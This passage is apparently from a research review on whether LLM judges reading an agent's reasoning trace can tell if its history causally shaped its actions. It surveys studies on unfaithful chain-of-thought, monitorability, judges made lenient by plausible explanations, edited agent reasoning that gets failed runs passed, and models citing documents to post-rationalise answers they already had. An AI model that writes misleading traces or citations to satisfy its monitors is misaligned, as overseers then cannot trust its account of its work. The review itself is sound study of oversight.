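A history can affect a response even when no single item in it does. Suppose a user has complained about long answers a dozen times, and the assistant now writes short ones. Deleting any one complaint would probably change nothing, while deleting all twelve might bring the long answers back. To reveal this effect, $h'$ has to remove the whole pattern of complaints. A judge that searches the trace for one particular earlier message would miss it.

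Finally, causal use of history can be bad. If a user asks for black shoes and the agent buys red ones because the user bought red ones last year, the history has affected the choice and made it worse. An agent that ignores an irrelevant purchase has done nothing wrong, even though its difference is zero. Whether the history changed the action and whether it should have are separate questions, and a judge that can give only a single yes or no will tend to merge them.

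### Why reading the trace cannot settle causal use

The two agents in the table that write the filter sentence have the same record, write the same trace and click the same button. A judge that sees only these three things cannot tell the agents apart, so if it gives a definite verdict, it will be wrong about one of them. A more capable judge would do no better, because the agents differ in what they would do with another record, and the judge never sees that.

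The same is true of the cited boiling point of ethanol. Wallat and colleagues call it *post-rationalisation* when a model already knows an answer and then finds a document to match. They point out that the output can be identical to that of a model that took the answer from the document.

Bürger and colleagues explain that rerunning the agent with an altered record and checking whether the click changes also can't settle a single case. Models choose their words partly at random, so the action can flip by chance. Fixing the random seed does not help, because a small change to the prompt can still change the rest of the text. A model could even write identical traces under two seeds, then change its answer under only one of them when the fact is removed. The same text would then count as both influenced and not influenced by the fact. A claim of causal use therefore has to be about how an agent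 tends to behave in a situation, and a single trace is one sample of that behaviour.

This argument rules out certainty, but a judge could still be right most of the time. If 90% of the agents that write the filter sentence also depend on the filter record, "used" is a good guess whenever the sentence appears. But someone would have to measure that percentage by changing records and observing what the agents do, and it could fall once agents are rewarded for writing the sentence.

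### When the agent has to write its reasoning down

A trace should be better evidence when the task is too hard to do without written reasoning, because the reasoning that matters should then be in the text. According to Bürger and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that the known cases of misleading traces came from tasks the model could do without writing anything. The model already had its answer, so the trace could be a rationalisation.

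The design of these models gives the argument some force. A language model does a limited amount of step-by-step computation for each word it produces, so to carry out a longer chain of steps it has to write something down and read it back. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, formalise this limit as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that a related measure has grown slowly across open models in recent years, but warn that some architectural changes could make traces much less useful for oversight.

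The best experimental support comes from METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems they could not solve on their own, along with clues to the answers, so a right answer meant the model had used the clue. Some clues stated the answer outright, and others took several steps to decipher. In 21,272 runs with clues the models could not decipher without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor said it was using a clue.

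Explicit mentions were much less reliable, even for the difficult clues. One of METR's invented examples shows how a trace can use a clue without honestly acknowledging it. The clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the trace attributes the multiplication to a dream before working through to 23. Whether a judge should pass this trace depends on whether it is checking for an honest reference to the clue, which is missing, or for the working, which is all there.

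The experiment made detection easier than it would usually be. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time unless METR used what it called a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use them. METR worried that such prompting could raise the rate of mentions. A clue that contains the whole answer is also unlike most history. An agent that must work out from twenty past purchases whether a new one fits the monthly budget will probably have to write out some of the sums. But "Set size filter to 42" needs no deciphering, and METR saw no strong reason to expect a clue that simple to appear in a trace.

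Bürger and colleagues found a further gap in the argument. Even when a task requires written reasoning, a particular fact may influence the answer without the model writing any reasoning about it. They gave Qwen3-8B thyroid cases and kept those it had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing correctly without a trace. For each fact about the patient, they sampled thousands of traces with and without it. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never presented either one as a reason.

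Most of the influence of these facts seems to have depended on the written reasoning, where they biased the steps without appearing as steps themselves. When the researchers inserted a fact but kept a trace written without it, the effect at the point where the model had settled on its answer was only about 7% of the total for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become reliable when a model has to devote many consecutive steps to the fact itself, but they have not tested this, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters.

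A model's need for the text also doesn't determine what form the text takes. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues more generally that a chain of thought is a learned representation, and that training a model to do a task well need not preserve distinctions that matter only to someone monitoring it.

### Which claim does each purpose need?

A developer who wants to catch an agent inventing past steps only needs to compare its mentions with a log. Someone who approves an agent's plans before it acts needs textual support, because they have to decide whether the stated reasons are true and sufficient. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow the trace and whether it contains all the reasoning the answer needed. Both measures suit this purpose, and the paper treats them as distinct from faithfulness.

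A reader who looks up the boiling point of ethanol needs a cited document that supports the figure, and it hardly matters whether the model already knew it. In fields such as law and medicine, Wallat and colleagues also want the cited document to have causally influenced the answer, because the documents are complex enough that readers may struggle to check the support themselves and end up trusting that the model worked from its sources.

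To decide whether a memory system is worth using, we need evidence from many runs that the agent's history changes its actions, and evidence that the changes are improvements. Training an agent to stop repeating itself also aims to have its history improve its actions. Rewarding the agent for mentioning its history can help only to the extent that writing the mention changes what it does next.

Causal evidence is also needed to show that something had *no* influence. Pearl quotes an American court as saying that the central question in employment discrimination is whether the employer would have done the same had the employee been of a different race and everything else been the same. Similarly, if a company claims its assistant ignores a customer's old health questions when it quotes a price, the question is whether the assistant would have quoted the same price had the customer never asked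 them. Given the thyroid results, a trace that never mentions the health questions is weak evidence that they didn't affect the price.

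## How accurately do LLM judges assess reasoning that they can only read?

A judge that reads only the trace can't establish causal use, but it could still be good at questions that can be answered from the text. It can look for a statement that an earlier fact influenced the decision, check whether each step follows from the ones before it, and notice when part of the argument is missing. Researchers have tested LLM judges on all three tasks, mostly with models released in 2024 and 2025. None of the tests had judges assess whether an agent's trace took its past actions into account, so they are indirect evidence about how well LLM judges can assess history use.

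### Does the trace credit the hint?

The closest test comes from an experiment in which Zaman and Srivastava gave models hints, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and needed to identify which traces acknowledged the hint's influence. A keyword search would have counted too many traces, because a model can repeat a hint and then reject it or work from its own knowledge.

They gave an LLM judge a demanding prompt, which asked it to decide whether the trace makes clear that the hint caused the model to pick its answer. The judge first copied up to three passages from the trace as evidence, then answered true or false. A trace passes if it gives the professor's suggestion as the reason for choosing B. It fails if it mentions the suggestion and then picks A, or if it claims that the model would have picked B anyway. By this standard, "I have already set the size filter. I will click the menu"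 would fail, but the judge in the HAR project probably passed similar remarks.

To check the judge, Zaman and Srivastava labelled 100 traces by hand, spread evenly across question sets and models. Their main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025, and they compared it with the older gpt-4o, from 2024. The percentages they report work out to these counts:

| Human label | Judge's answer | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-4o |
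|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 5 | 4 |
| True | False | 11 | 12 |
| False | True | 9 | 1 |
| False | False | 75 | 83 |
| | Agreement with human labels | 80% | 87% |

Only 16 of the 100 traces acknowledged the hint, so 80% agreement with the human labels is not a strong result. A program that always answered false would have agreed 84% of the time, which is more often than gpt-oss-20b and within three points of gpt-4o.

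The judges differ more in precision, the share of their "true" answers that match the human labels. Precision was 36% for gpt-oss-20b (5 of 14) and 80% for gpt-4o (4 of 5), though five cases are very few to base a percentage on. Each judge missed at least 11 of the 16 acknowledgements.

How much these errors matter depends on the purpose. Zaman and Srivastava were studying traces that did not acknowledge the hint, so they worried most about the missed acknowledgements. They reran some of their tests with only traces that contained none of the hint's words, and the results barely changed. A developer who rewards each "true" verdict would worry more about the nine traces that gpt-oss-20b passed by mistake.

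Bürger and colleagues used a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which agreed with human labels more often. But its task was to separate facts used in a trace's reasoning from facts only mentioned there, which may be easier than deciding whether a trace acknowledges an influence. The agreement rate again depends on how common each label was.

The human labels in the hint experiment are also based on the text, which they describe correctly. All 100 traces came from runs in which the model changed its answer after the researchers added a hint. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random variation can't explain the changes, although in some runs any extra line might have had the same effect. If the question had been whether the model causally used the hint, the right verdict would therefore have been "used" in nearly every case, including the 84 that the human readers labelled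 false.

For the same reason, this sample can't show how often a judge gives false credit. Measuring that would require traces that cite a hint in runs where the model would have given the same answer without it, and the sample probably had few or none. It could contain the opposite mistake, though. If a trace claimed that the model would have picked B anyway, a judge that followed its instructions would answer "false", even though the claim would be untrue, because the researchers only hinted at answers that the model had not picked by itself.

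*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) aims more ambitiously to determine whether a particular trace reflects the model's internal decision process. It contains over 1,000 traces from four models in four subject areas, each with a label, reasons for the label and the steps that support it, and uses them to compare eleven detection methods, including LLM judges. The labels come from people, who can only look for warning signs in the text, such as an argument that leads to one answer and ends with another. A judge that agrees with them has learned to notice similar signs, which would be useful, but it could also miss what they miss.

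### Finding the step that does not follow

Human labels are less of a problem if researchers create the faults themselves, as Mittal and Arike (2026) did with mathematical solutions in *C²-Faith*. They selected 450 solutions from PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 human labels for individual steps in model-written solutions. Each selected solution had at least five steps, and annotators had marked every step as correct and useful. The median solution had 13 steps.

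In each solution, an LLM rewrote one step so that it no longer followed from the earlier steps but would still look plausible by itself. It might change "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". The altered step fell between 30% and 90% of the way through the solution, so a judge could not succeed by checking only the beginning and the end.

The judges were GPT-4.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, all from 2025. In one experiment they read the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In another they read the whole solution and named the first faulty step or reported that there was none. Mittal and Arike also ran both experiments on the original solutions to count false alarms.

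| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judging one step** | | | |
| Altered steps caught | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Original steps wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| **Judging a whole solution** | | | |
| Altered solutions flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Exact step identified | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Intact solutions wrongly flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

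DeepSeek-V3.1 detected more of the altered steps than any other judge, but it also wrongly flagged nearly three in ten correct steps. The smaller o4-mini detected almost as many altered steps with about a third of the false alarms.

All three judges did much worse on whole solutions. Even o4-mini found fault with 40.4% of the solutions that had none, and GPT-4.1 did so with more than half. Length is probably part of the reason. If a judge wrongly flags 10.4% of correct steps and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 13 steps is

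$$1 - (1 - 0.104)^{13} \approx 0.76.$$

In practice o4-mini did better than this, so it wasn't treating a solution as 13 separate tests. But a long trace still gives a judge more chances to find something wrong.

The judges may also have lacked information. They received the steps of each solution without the problem, and the prompt for judging single steps told them to check that the earlier steps contained everything needed to derive the step. A valid step that used a number from the problem could then look unsupported. A history-use judge could make the same mistake about an accurate reference to an earlier action if its copy of the history were shorter than the agent's.

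Judges were often close when they named the wrong step. When they flagged an altered solution, between 76% and 81% of their answers were within two steps of the fault, and wrong answers tended to name a step before it. That is accurate enough to direct a human reviewer to the right part of a trace, but less useful for a reward that scores individual steps, because the training algorithm would penalise a correct step near the faulty one.

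Judges also missed some faults much more often than others. In Mittal and Arike's single-step results, the altered steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols than the ones it missed. It caught 93% to 95% of the changes that swapped only a number or an operator, but 81% of the 37 steps that the LLM had reworded more heavily. When it accepted a bad step, its explanation was often just that the step "directly follows". An agent's trace about filters and buttons is mostly ordinary prose with few symbols to check, so the mathematical results may overstate how well the same judges would do on it.

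### Noticing what is missing

An argument can also fail by leaving something out. In their last experiment, Mittal and Arike deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps from the middle part of each solution. Judges then scored how much of the necessary reasoning remained on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means all of it and 3 means most but not all.

| Middle steps deleted | Reference score | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
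|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

With 70% of the middle steps deleted, the judges still gave average scores close to 3. They were also poor at ranking solutions by completeness. The correlation between their scores and the reference scores never exceeded 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the order. At the lowest deletion rate, DeepSeek-V3.1's scores had almost no correlation with the reference because it gave nearly every solution full marks. Scores this similar would also give a training algorithm little to learn from.

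The reference scores are open to question. GPT-4.1, one of the three judges, produced them with the added help of the original solution and a list of the deleted steps. There are no human scores to check whether 2.17 is about right. Some deleted steps may also have mattered little. Still, the judges' average scores fell by less than a point between the lightest and heaviest deletions, which seems very little.

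To notice a gap in reasoning, a judge has to work out what is missing. A capable model can often fill the gap so easily that it doesn't notice it, although the experiment doesn't show whether this happened. If it did, a judge could make the same mistake when assessing whether a trace used its history. For example, the shopping agent might write, "I have already set the size filter. I will click 'Price: low to high'." A judge can easily supply the missing thought, that there is no need to open the filter panel again, and then credit the agent with an argument it never wrote.

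Mittal and Arike say their two tests measure the "causality" and "coverage" of a trace, and they treat both as parts of faithfulness. They use "causality" to mean that each step follows logically from earlier ones. Both tests assess textual support, which a judge can check using only the trace and the facts given in the problem. Neither measures causal use, because neither shows whether the model's answer depended on the steps.

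### Why plausible reasoning earns credit

Judges in these experiments knew they were grading the reasoning. Reasoning can also affect a judge's verdict on something else, such as whether an answer is correct. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked judges whether one model's answers to questions were right. Each judge saw the answer alone and, separately, with the trace that led to it.

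The small model Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% of 500 factual questions correctly, so judges should have rejected most of its answers. Tu and colleagues report the judges' errors as shares of all answers. The table converts them into separate shares of the wrong answers and the right answers, rounded to whole percentages.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | Wrong answers accepted: with trace | Right answers rejected: answer only | Right answers rejected: with trace |
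|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Reading the traces made Qwen3-8B accept nearly everything. One trace assigned a Green Day song to the wrong album, then reasoned coherently to the wrong name for the woman in the song's video. A judge that doesn't know the facts has little evidence except that coherence.

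Stronger judges seem to have used the traces to find errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted far fewer wrong answers once it could read the reasoning, but it also rejected 44% of the right ones. Its accuracy still rose from 75.8% to 84.0% because most of the answers were wrong. A bias towards accepting answers can also raise accuracy on easier questions, where most answers are right. On school maths problems where 94% of the answers were right, Qwen3-8B approved 99% of them after reading the traces, and its accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6%.

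When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and traces, every judge, including the stronger ones, was more likely to accept the answers after reading the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's traces look convincing even when they lead to wrong answers.

They also tested what makes a trace convincing by inserting four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit in days, into traces from Qwen3-8B without changing the answers. When the statements came at the beginning of the trace, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%, even though nearly 45% of the answers in this sample were right. The same statements had much less effect on GPT-4o at the end of the trace, where it still accepted 39.2%. Replacing true statements with false ones lowered acceptance for some judges, but more false statements did not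 consistently lower it further.

A judge has some reason to distrust an answer that comes with an odd trace, but its verdict can depend heavily on how well the trace reads. An agent that mentions its history in a smooth, relevant-sounding sentence may get more credit than one that relies on its history but writes clumsily.

These judges had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them easier to sway, and most of them predate 2026. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models. It gave 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, then added different explanations for the same answer. The judges could check everything against the image, much as a history-use judge can check a trace against the record of past actions.

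The main set contained 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The table gives the share of wrong answers that some of the judges rejected:

| Judge | No explanation | Short justification | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6% | 17.7% | 12.5% |
| Average of all 14 | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% |

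Showing judges a reasoning trace lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected by 13.8 percentage points on average. For the eight open models, the drop was about 20 points. Four of the six commercial models also became more lenient, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more wrong answers with the trace than without it. Each wrong answer counts for about one point, so Luna's increase comes from roughly six to ten answers. On a second set of questions, Luna also became more lenient.

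The judges also became less likely to reject right answers. To separate a change in leniency from a change in ability, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions. Let $R_w$ be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and $R_r$ the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_r), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(R_w) + z(R_r)].$$

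The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and smaller proportions become negative. A larger $d'$ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a smaller $c$ means it accepts more answers, both right and wrong.

Without explanations, the average judge rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers and 23.3% of the right ones, which gives $d' \approx 0.54$ and $c \approx -0.46$. With short justifications, the rates were 29.7% and 12.6%, which gives $d' \approx 0.61$ and $c \approx -0.84$. The judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones ($d'$) hardly changed, but they became much more willing to accept answers (lower $c$). When calculated separately for each judge, $c$ fell by an average of 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the kind of explanation, and the change in $d'$ was too small to distinguish from zero.

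This happens only when the explanation fits the answer. Generic text that resembled an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, and a trace written for a different question made them much stricter. Cai and colleagues tried 41 rhetorical techniques to persuade the judges, including threats, and on average they were no more effective than an ordinary justification.

The judges did use the images, since they usually became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers replaced the images with blanks. Persuasive explanations made the judges accept more wrong answers even on a set of easy questions, which they answered correctly 93.2% of the time by themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 77% with a persuasive one. The effect persisted when judges had to reason before giving a verdict.

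Judges of agents seem to have the same weakness. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that changing a web agent's written reasoning, but not its actions or observations, can make judges pass many more failed runs.

Judges in these studies assessed whether an answer or a run was successful, so the results don't measure how often a judge would wrongly credit a trace with using its history. But they suggest how this could happen, because a statement like "I have already set the size filter, so I will sort by price" is specific, relevant and easy to believe, like the explanations that made judges more lenient. Judges in the image experiment could at least check the explanation against a picture, but a record of past actions can't show why the agent clicked.

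### Can the judge explain its verdict?

Developers often ask a judge to give a reason for its verdict, as Wang and colleagues did when they rewarded their screen agent. The reason makes the verdict easier to review, but it is also text from a language model, so it may not describe what produced the verdict.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* by having judges compare two summaries of the same document. In most experiments, one LLM had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the judges had little reason to prefer either. The researchers labeled summaries as the work of an LLM or an older extraction program, and changed the labels without changing the summaries. The judges were five open models with seven to nine billion parameters, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

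In one condition, each judge gave a verdict after seeing false labels, and then saw the correct labels. Judges that gave a direct verdict with a short explanation changed it in 76% to 85% of cases. Asking them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made almost no difference, with changes in 76% to 82% of cases. The rate fell to between 5% and 22% when judges first had to write notes with quotations and then score the summaries using only those notes.

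The size of this improvement is hard to interpret. Judges that wrote notes first called the unlabelled summaries a tie in 82% to 94% of cases, whereas direct judges almost never did. A tie was usually the right verdict, but more ties also meant fewer preferences that a new label could reverse. Tapwal and colleagues don't describe asking the judges again without changing the labels, so the judges may have reversed some verdicts because they were asked to reconsider. They also report no confidence intervals, and their judges were small models.

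The experiment is still a reason to be careful with judges' explanations. The summaries had not changed, so they could not explain a new verdict, yet the judge would again justify its choice by their qualities. In a separate test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text because they suspected that judges would reward the length and call it "detail". Judges did shift towards the longer summary, and their explanations often echoed the cue. Similarly, a history-use judge could pass a trace because it is long or confident, then quote the sentence about the size filter as its reason. Because the quotation would be accurate, a developer who checked it against the trace would find nothing wrong.

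## Does behaviour change when the history is removed or altered?

Testing whether an agent's history affects its behaviour means changing the history and observing what the agent does. Researchers have run versions of this experiment on agents with stored memories and on models that cite documents.

### The same screen without the filter entry

Suppose the shopping agent is using the app that hides its active filters. An experimenter saves the full input the agent uses to choose its next action: the goal, the screen, the instructions and the list of past actions. She then edits one past action in a copy of this input.

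Deleting the entry "Set size filter to 42" removes that information from the history. Replacing it with "Closed the newsletter pop-up" also removes the information but keeps the list the same length, so a change in behaviour can't come from the length. An experimenter could also contradict the entry with "Cleared the size filter". An agent that relies on its record should then go back to the filter panel.

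Next, she runs the agent many times on each version, lets it write a new trace each time, and counts its clicks. Suppose it clicks "Price: low to high" in 16 of 20 runs with the original record and in 9 of 20 without the filter entry.

The counts could differ by chance even if the entry had no effect. A second batch of runs on the unchanged record shows how much they vary. If the agent's true rate is 80%, two batches of 20 will rarely differ by more than five clicks, so a gap of seven suggests that the entry matters. The estimated effect is 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of

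$$0.35 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{20} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{20}} \approx 0.35 \pm 0.28.$$

The true effect could be between about 7 and 63 percentage points. With 200 runs of each version and the same percentages, the range would narrow to 26 to 44 points.

Even then, the result would apply only to this screen, record and edit. By the formula that Bürger and colleagues use, the entry influenced at least 0.35/0.80, or about 44%, of the price clicks, but nobody could tell which ones. The experimenter should also check what the agent did in the other 11 runs without the entry. If it opened the filter panel, it behaved as an agent without that information should. If it stopped to ask why its list skips from step 4 to step 6, it was reacting to the edit.

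It also matters how soon after the change a researcher checks the agent's behaviour. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes how a small change to an agent's earlier reasoning can grow as it leads to different tool calls, observations and attempts at recovery. On 80 tasks, deleting all of the agent's past reasoning raised its average reward from 0.627 to 0.718, so the deletions affected the outcome. A researcher can find which decisions changed by comparing the agent's next action with and without the deleted reasoning, but not by comparing final rewards.

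### Logs and lessons from earlier tasks

The most extensive test of this kind covers *self-evolving agents*, which save material from past tasks and add relevant parts to the prompt for a new one, without changing the underlying model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, distinguish two kinds of saved material. Raw experience is a log of the observations and actions from an earlier task. Condensed experience is a short lesson drawn from such logs, for example to add a person's role to a search that keeps returning the wrong person.

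They altered both kinds and measured how often the agents still succeeded:

| Change | Raw experience | Condensed experience |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Keep the heading, delete the logs | Keep the heading, delete the lessons |
| Irrelevant | Insert logs from unrelated tasks | Insert general remarks, such as one about literary genres |
| Shuffle | Put the steps in random order | Not used |
| Corrupt | Not used | Replace some words with error markers |
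| Filler | Not used | Replace all the text with symbols |

Some runs omitted the whole section, including its heading. The experiments covered four agent systems, 13 models and nine sets of tasks, including web shopping, household chores in a text simulation and factual questions.

Altering the raw logs usually lowered success considerably, while altering the lessons made little difference. The household simulation, ALFWorld, has 134 tasks, so the percentages that Zhao and colleagues give for a system called G-Memory translate into these counts:

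| Model | Change | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | None | 78.4% | 105 |
| | Irrelevant logs in place of curated examples | 47.8% | 64 |
| | The agents' own logs emptied | 71.6% | 96 |
| | Lessons replaced with symbols | 77.6% | 104 |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 75.4% | 101 |
| | The agents' own logs shuffled | 47.0% | 63 |

Replacing the lessons with symbols reduced the number of completed tasks by one, and replacing the curated logs reduced it by 41. The nine-task drop from emptying the agents' own logs is less convincing, although Zhao and colleagues present it as large. Two independent groups of 134 tasks could easily differ that much by chance. The researchers used the same tasks both times, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but they don't describe repeated runs of the unchanged agents, which would show how much the scores vary.

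The pattern also held for newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a system called ExpeL, succeeded on 53% of 100 factual questions with the original lessons and on between 47% and 56% with altered ones. Across six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, larger models succeeded more often, but the gap between logs and lessons remained.

One possible explanation is that the detailed logs obscure the lessons. Zhao and colleagues tested this with ReasoningBank, a system that stores only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success in all four kinds of web task, but replacing them with irrelevant remarks or strings of symbols worked about as well as keeping them. They suggest that the agent may respond more to having a block of text in that place than to what the text says.

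These results don't show that agents ignore their lessons. The corrupted versions leave much of the advice readable. In one example, the agent can still learn to look up an exact name when search results are ambiguous. The irrelevant remarks and symbols contain no such advice, but similar success rates wouldn't rule out a change in behaviour, because an agent can act differently and succeed just as often.

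If lessons help on some tasks and hurt on others, the average can stay flat even though many decisions change. Zhao and colleagues' examples suggest that this happens. They looked at tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. In one, a customer wanted to know the refund for a cancelled order, including shipping. The agent cited a stored lesson against opening an order's details if the total was visible, so it reported a visible total of $2,126.32 and failed. Without the lessons, it opened the order and gave the correct amount, $365.42. Random variation could explain some of these reversals, but here the agent gave the lesson as its reason for skipping a step.

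The failures also point to one of the causes Zhao and colleagues propose, that many lessons are vague or don't fit the current task. Lessons that distracted the agent from its goal caused 62% to 79% of failures with Qwen3-32B, depending on the kind of web task, and 19% to 45% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Other failures occurred because the agent assumed that a page worked as an earlier one had, or drew a conclusion without checking it.

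They also suspect that models favour the current task over anything the models retrieve. They examined this using gradients, which estimate how much the output would shift if part of the input changed slightly. In the Qwen3 models, the lessons had little influence in any layer, the logs had a moderate influence, and the current task dominated the later layers.

Finally, an agent may not need its history. On two sets of 100 questions that require combining several facts, Qwen3-32B got 62 right on the first and 48 on the second with its normal experience. With altered logs it got 63 to 65 and 43 to 47, so altering even the raw logs made little difference. *PABU* (2026) finds that which parts of the history matter depends on the task. Agents in ALFWorld needed a record of their actions but not necessarily of what they had observed. Past observations were more important in TextCraft, where agents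 follow recipes.

Zhao and colleagues call an agent faithful to its experience if altering the experience changes its behaviour. This defines faithfulness as causal use, so an agent that sensibly ignores a vague lesson counts as unfaithful, even if it never claimed to follow the lesson.

Agents can also use their memories badly. Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *EvoMemState* that when a memory system had retrieved everything relevant to a request, agents gave the right answer only 50.5% of the time on average. They trained a model to write notes on how each memory applies to the current request. The model's reward was another agent's score with the notes minus that agent's score without them, so notes that made the answers worse earned a negative reward.

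### Citations that follow four words

A citation implies that the model used the cited document. Wallat and colleagues illustrate post-rationalisation, in which a model cites a document to support an answer it already had, with a question about the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that already knows the answer might cite the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin", and a reader could notice that the document doesn't support the answer. If the model cites the other document, the citation does support the answer, so a reader can't tell from it that the model didn't use the document.

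To look for this behaviour, they tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for answering from retrieved documents. After it had answered a question with citations, they copied a cited phrase, typically two to four tokens, to the end of a different document, one that shouldn't matter, and asked the question again. If a model cites a source because it used that source, adding an irrelevant document shouldn't move the citation as long as the answer stays the same.

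The same phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those cases, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it came from a random topic, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues took these citations as signs of post-rationalisation. The 57% rate applies to documents with a planted phrase, so it doesn't mean that 57% of the citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful.

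In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* with a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still there.

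They also added a control that the original experiment lacked. For each planted phrase, they asked how often the model would cite the same document without it, and subtracted:

$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control}).$$

In the main version of the test, the phrase goes into a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited for that claim. Removing the phrase restores the original input, and these models always chose the most probable next word, so the control rate is zero. The control matters more for passages that the model already cites for another reason. The model cited such passages somewhere in its answer 100% of the time before planting and 79% to 90% of the time after. When only citations for the planted claim are counted, the effect is 11 to 20 percentage points.

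Khan and Bhuyan mainly wanted to know whether training a model to find correct answers also improves its citations. They compared the base model with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other researchers had trained from it with reinforcement learning. All three agents earned rewards for correct final answers, and R-Search also earned rewards for steps in its search. No reward depended on whether a cited passage had led the model to write the sentence beside it.

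All four models received the same five passages for each question. The comparison is a *difference-in-differences*, which here means the agent's Attr minus the base model's. A negative number means that the agent post-rationalised less. The table gives these estimates in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | NQ | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's rate | 14.0% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
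| Search-R1 | −1.2 (−6.9 to 4.2) | +4.3 (−0.5 to 9.7) | −0.9 (−4.9 to 3.2) | +1.3 (−0.5 to 3.0) |
| ReSearch | +0.1 (−3.9 to 4.2) | −1.6 (−5.1 to 2.3) | −1.2 (−4.9 to 2.5) | +0.8 (−0.7 to 2.2) |
| R-Search | +0.7 (−4.6 to 5.0) | +3.1 (−1.4 to 7.3) | +3.8 (−0.3 to 8.0) | +3.0 (1.2 to 4.8) |

No agent showed a clear improvement. The only statistically significant result was a 3.0-point increase for R-Search on RAGTruth, which is in the wrong direction. The increase was smaller and not significant when Khan and Bhuyan counted citations anywhere in the answer, or when they planted the phrase in a passage from another question.

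The experiment could reliably detect changes of about seven points, which would rule out a very large improvement. But the base rate on NQ is only 14%, so a seven-point drop would halve it, and Search-R1's interval on that dataset almost includes a drop that large. The results are therefore compatible with a useful improvement on some datasets, although the estimates don't suggest one.

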